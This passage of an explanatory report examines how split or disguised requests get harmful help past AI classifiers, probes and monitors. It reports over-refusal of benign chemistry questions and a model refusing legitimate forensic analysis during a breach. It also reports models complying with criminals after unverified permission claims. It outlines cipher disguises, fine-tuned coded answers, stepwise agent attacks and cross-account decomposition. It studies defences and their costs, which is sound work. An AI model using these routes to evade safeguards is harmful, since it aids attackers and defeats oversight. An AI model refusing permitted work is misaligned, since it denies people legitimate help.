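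Refusals can be concentrated in particular subjects, such as chemistry. The public demonstration of Anthropic's first classifiers refused 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that the same system refused 99.92% of a set of seemingly benign questions about making organic chemicals. Later versions refuse much less overall, but Cunningham and colleagues note that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

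Developers usually set a classifier's threshold using ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This protects the average user from false alarms but gives little assurance to someone whose work looks like an attack. For split requests, measuring the harm gap on the check instead of the model would be a fairer test.

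### A checker that reads less well than the model

The strongest argument against relying on a separate classifier is that it usually has to be cheaper to run, and so less capable, than the model it guards. This hardly matters for a word split in two, but it could matter for hidden letters or layers of encoding. Anthropic's latest classifiers build on Claude Haiku 4.5, and Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not. An attacker could therefore look for a disguise that the model can read and the classifier can't. If the model's answer were equally obscure, an exchange classifier could read neither the prompt nor the answer.

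Familiarity with a code can matter as much as general ability. In *Trojan-Speak* (2026), a version of Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned to answer in code got nearly all of its answers past the Constitutional Classifiers. The attack requires fine-tuning access, so someone with only a chat window could not use it. The fine-tuned model was no larger than the one used for Anthropic's recent classifiers, so a classifier as large as the model would not necessarily have stopped the attack.

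A company could block anything its classifier can't decode, but that would again block people with legitimate codes and puzzles. It could also use a classifier as capable as the model and save money by running it only on suspicious exchanges. A cheaper first-stage classifier would then have to flag suspicious exchanges it can't decode. That is easier than decoding them, but it makes the first stage more likely to react to the template.

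Probes handle this problem better because they read the activations of the model that decodes the request. As the model gets better at reading disguised requests, the probe still has access to what it decoded. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. But the disguise may remove the signal of harm from the activations, and the corrected probe results from Zhang, Xu and colleagues are a reason to test probes on split requests before relying on them.

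A developer could train the model to restate a reassembled request in plain words before answering, a more modest goal than training it to refuse. A much weaker classifier could then judge the request, since a sentence like "how do I grow a pineapple" is easy to interpret. Training a model to report what it has understood may be easier than training it to make the right decision under pressure from the template, and harmless puzzles would still get answered. This would work only if the model restated the request accurately even when the template contained instructions not to, and an attacker would target that step in the next template.

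## When the fragments are spread over turns, documents or sessions

A split prompt delivers all its pieces in one message, but an attacker can also spread them over several messages, documents or separate conversations. Whether the model gets a chance to refuse then depends on where the pieces are combined.

A user might type "pine" in one message and "apple" in the next, then ask how to grow the combined word. The model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so by the third message it has the same fragments it would have if they had all come in one prompt, and it can still refuse. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of long-dialogue research, reports that safety training works quite well on every turn of such a conversation except the last, where the parts are combined.

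The fragments can also be spread over several documents that a model reads together. A company might screen job applications with an assistant, using software that pastes the CV, cover letter and form answers into one prompt. An applicant puts "pine" in the CV, "apple" in the letter and a request for growing advice on the form. A scanner that checks each document separately finds nothing about pineapples. The assistant receives all three together and may include advice on growing pineapples in its report for the recruiter.

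The assistant could refuse to discuss pineapples, but that would solve only part of the problem. The application is also a prompt injection, and a check for harmful content can miss an injection that asks for something harmless, such as ranking this candidate first. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found that monitors judging the content of a conversation did little better than guessing on injected instructions, with an AUC of 0.52. Monitors that judged the assistant's actions reached 0.99. (The injected instructions arrived in one piece, so these tests don't cover instructions split between documents.)

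Sometimes the model never sees the pieces together. A user asks in one session how to root the leafy top of a tropical plant, in another which soil suits a plant that needs acidic conditions, and in a third how warm to keep a potted plant. No session mentions pineapples, and the company allows all three answers. The user combines them and grows a pineapple. None of the three explanations for a missing refusal applies, because the model never received or reconstructed the forbidden question and so had nothing to refuse.

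This kind of splitting is more work for the attacker. In a single prompt, the attacker only has to cut up the wording, but a fragment like "pine" sent alone in a separate session produces nothing useful. Across sessions, the attacker has to divide the task into questions that each have a useful answer, and then know how to use the answers.

### Harmful tasks requested in steps

*Helpful to a Fault* by Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tests AI agents on 44 harmful tasks, each in four wordings, for a total of 176 prompts. Its main score is the percentage of checks that an agent's actions pass, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order, so it measures how much of the task the agent carried out. Digital Trends, a technology news site, reported that the researchers, at the Swiss university EPFL, had tested 176 harmful scenarios, and that models were in some cases twice as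 likely to complete a harmful task when the request came in small steps. The paper's main score does not measure that likelihood.

An automated attacker with an innocent cover story requested each task in steps and adapted when the agent refused. The table compares the scores from these attacks with the scores from requesting the whole task in one prompt.

| Agent's model | One prompt | In steps, best of up to 5 plans | In steps, best of up to 10 plans |
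|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

The score roughly doubled for three of the five models, but the comparison favours the stepwise attack, which was allowed up to ten plans and kept the best score, while the single prompt was tried once. The stepwise attack also added a cover story, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. Gemini's gain is small enough that it could be chance.

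Talokar and colleagues also tested defences on Qwen3-Next. A classifier that checked each user message lowered the harmful score in English by only 3.8%. A safety instruction in the system prompt lowered it by 38.9%, but also lowered the score on harmless tasks by 5.7%. The model evidently had enough information to refuse more often than it did, which is expected when all the steps are in the same conversation.

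### Answers combined outside the model

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, divided two harmful tasks into parts and gave the parts to nine models in a single prompt, over one conversation, or in separate sessions. An attack counted as a success if the combined output met at least half the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% for the single prompt, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions.

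Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts were in separate sessions, which fits the idea that the models were responding to the combination. But two tasks are a narrow basis for a general claim, and separating the parts made no meaningful difference for two of the models.

A program can divide the request and combine the answers. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used a small model with its refusals removed to ask a stronger commercial model separate technical questions without revealing the harmful goal. For hacking exercises, they selected tasks that the stronger model could do but refused under an added safety policy, and that the small model failed three times without help.

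When a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model combined the answers, it solved 8 of 14 such tasks with help from GPT-5.5 and 7 of 9 with help from Claude Opus 4.8. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma solved only 2 of 21 with GPT-5.5 and 4 of 15 with Opus. On a harder set based on real software, another model of about 30 billion parameters solved none of the 22 tasks it attempted with GPT-5.5 or the 13 with Opus, so permitted answers are evidently of little use to a model that can't fit them together.

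These rates apply only to the selected tasks, and some successes may be luck, since each task that failed three times got up to three more attempts. A larger problem is that the models refused because of the added policy. Without it, the stronger models completed the same tasks when asked directly, even with their companies' usual safeguards in place, so an attacker would not have needed to split them.

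The biology tests are closer to a real refusal because GPT-5.5's own safeguards blocked the direct requests. A language model scored the written answers out of 100. The small model averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with planning software and the scoring criteria, and 83.1 when it could also consult GPT-5.5. The paper's summary gives the rise from 62.3 to 83.1, but consultation accounts for only 7.8 points of it. The scores measure how good the written answers are, which may not translate into the ability to carry them out. Consultation tended to help less at stages where GPT-5.5's classifiers blocked many questions, so refusing individual questions still has some effect.

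Russinovich and colleagues point out that filters could classify every exchange correctly and the combined result could still be harmful. Even a classifier that checks each question together with its answer would let the exchange through, because both are permitted.

### What criminals' logs contain

*Keep going bro youve got this*, a study that Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published in August 2026, gives some evidence of what criminals actually do, whereas experiments show only what can work. The researchers collected prompt logs and other files that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex had left on the machines of people who used the assistants for crime or security research.

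They found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, users claimed to have permission, saying that they owned the target or that the work was for a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. In one case, a model described a bulk-mail operation as close to phishing, then stopped objecting when the user claimed, without proof, that the recipients were members of the user's own site.

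The researchers also found users splitting risky work across sessions and files. A toolkit called Hephaestus divided hacking campaigns among more than a dozen narrowly defined agents, none of which had the full objective. The logs showed little or no resistance from the models. Mascellino's (2026) news report, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, puts splitting in its headline, but Cisco Talos gives at least as much weight to the unverified claims.

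For everyday cybercrime, disguise within a single prompt probably matters less than the amount of research on it suggests. A claim of ownership takes one sentence and lets the model work in plain language. Zhu and colleagues' preliminary test suggested that a disguise can make the model worse at long tasks, so someone who wants weeks of programming help has little reason to use one.

Security work is a special case, however, because the same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the target. A claim of permission is much less plausible when the request is about chemical weapons. Companies also guard that subject more strictly, and testers who attacked Anthropic's classifiers on it did scatter and disguise their requests. Disguise may therefore matter most where simpler methods fail.

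Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had exposed the logs online by accident, so the collection probably also overrepresents careless people. Hackers careful enough to encode their requests may also protect their logs. Cisco Talos gives no overall count of attempts or refusals, so the logs can't provide a success rate for splitting or any other method.

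They also don't show what caused a model to comply. It might have answered the same request without the claim of ownership, or with all the work in one session. Some models did resist. One objected to a user's tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after building the basic version. Another user met resistance and switched to an uncensored model.

### Message, conversation or account

Researchers disagree about how much a monitor should judge at once. Checking single messages takes little compute and needs no stored history, but it fails when each message is harmless on its own. Judging the whole conversation covers the cases where the model itself combines the pieces.

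A long conversation raises the question of when to step in. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when an agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. If an agent is helping in a garden, an alarm at the first mention of soil would interrupt harmless work, and one after the pineapple is in the pot would come too late. They therefore divide the share of harmful conversations that a monitor flags into three parts,

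$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmful}) = \rho_{\text{early}} + \rho_{\text{timed}} + \rho_{\text{late}},$$

and count only $\rho_{\text{timed}}$ as success. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished split harmful tasks from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95. But all 17 monitor configurations did poorly at raising the first alarm inside the window, even with an allowance for false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations.

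Isak and Dressman argue for judging the account over time. Their detector, Magnet, works from an expert's list of the components of each harmful task. For each session $j$ it records which components the model supplied, as a row of ones and zeros $v_j$, and it combines the rows with a logical "or":

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n.$$

For pineapples, the components might be rooting, soil and warmth. Magnet flags an account once it has collected a set fraction of them. In a test on 336 cases, Magnet caught 75% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately. If half the cases were harmless, as the balanced design suggests, the published figures imply that Magnet flagged about 4% of the harmless ones and the other detector about 2%.

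A false positive rate of four per cent would be high in practice because attackers are rare. If 100 of a company's million users were attackers, Magnet would catch 75 of them at these rates and flag about 40,000 innocent people. The record also never shrinks, so a gardener who asks about rooting one year and soil the next could eventually look like an attacker.

Blocking such people can also do harm. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how, in July 2026, a cloud model refused to analyse forensic data for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a breach. An account monitor that treats security work as suspicious could cause the same problem, though this refusal did not come from one.

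Judging by account also fails if the attacker uses several accounts. If three accounts ask the three plant questions, they may belong to three gardeners or to one person who will combine the answers, and the company's records could be identical in both cases. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no monitor can distinguish the two cases from those records alone.

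They also tested monitors on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same components. One monitor had perfect information about which component each request supplied. When it pooled the requests of all users, it could stop every attack in the main test, but only by refusing 22.3% of the harmless requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it refused no harmless requests, but it missed every attack that used a new account for each request. The traffic was artificial, so these figures don't show how often real attackers spread their work this way.

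Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks or making new accounts costly, and they acknowledge that this would reduce access and privacy. Isak and Dressman mention linking accounts through payment details, device fingerprints or IP addresses. A company would then hold a long record of each person's questions, tied to a real identity, and staff could end up reading innocent people's conversations to check false alarms. The record would still not cover questions sent to a competitor's model or, as Russinovich and colleagues note, the final assembly on the attacker's own computer.
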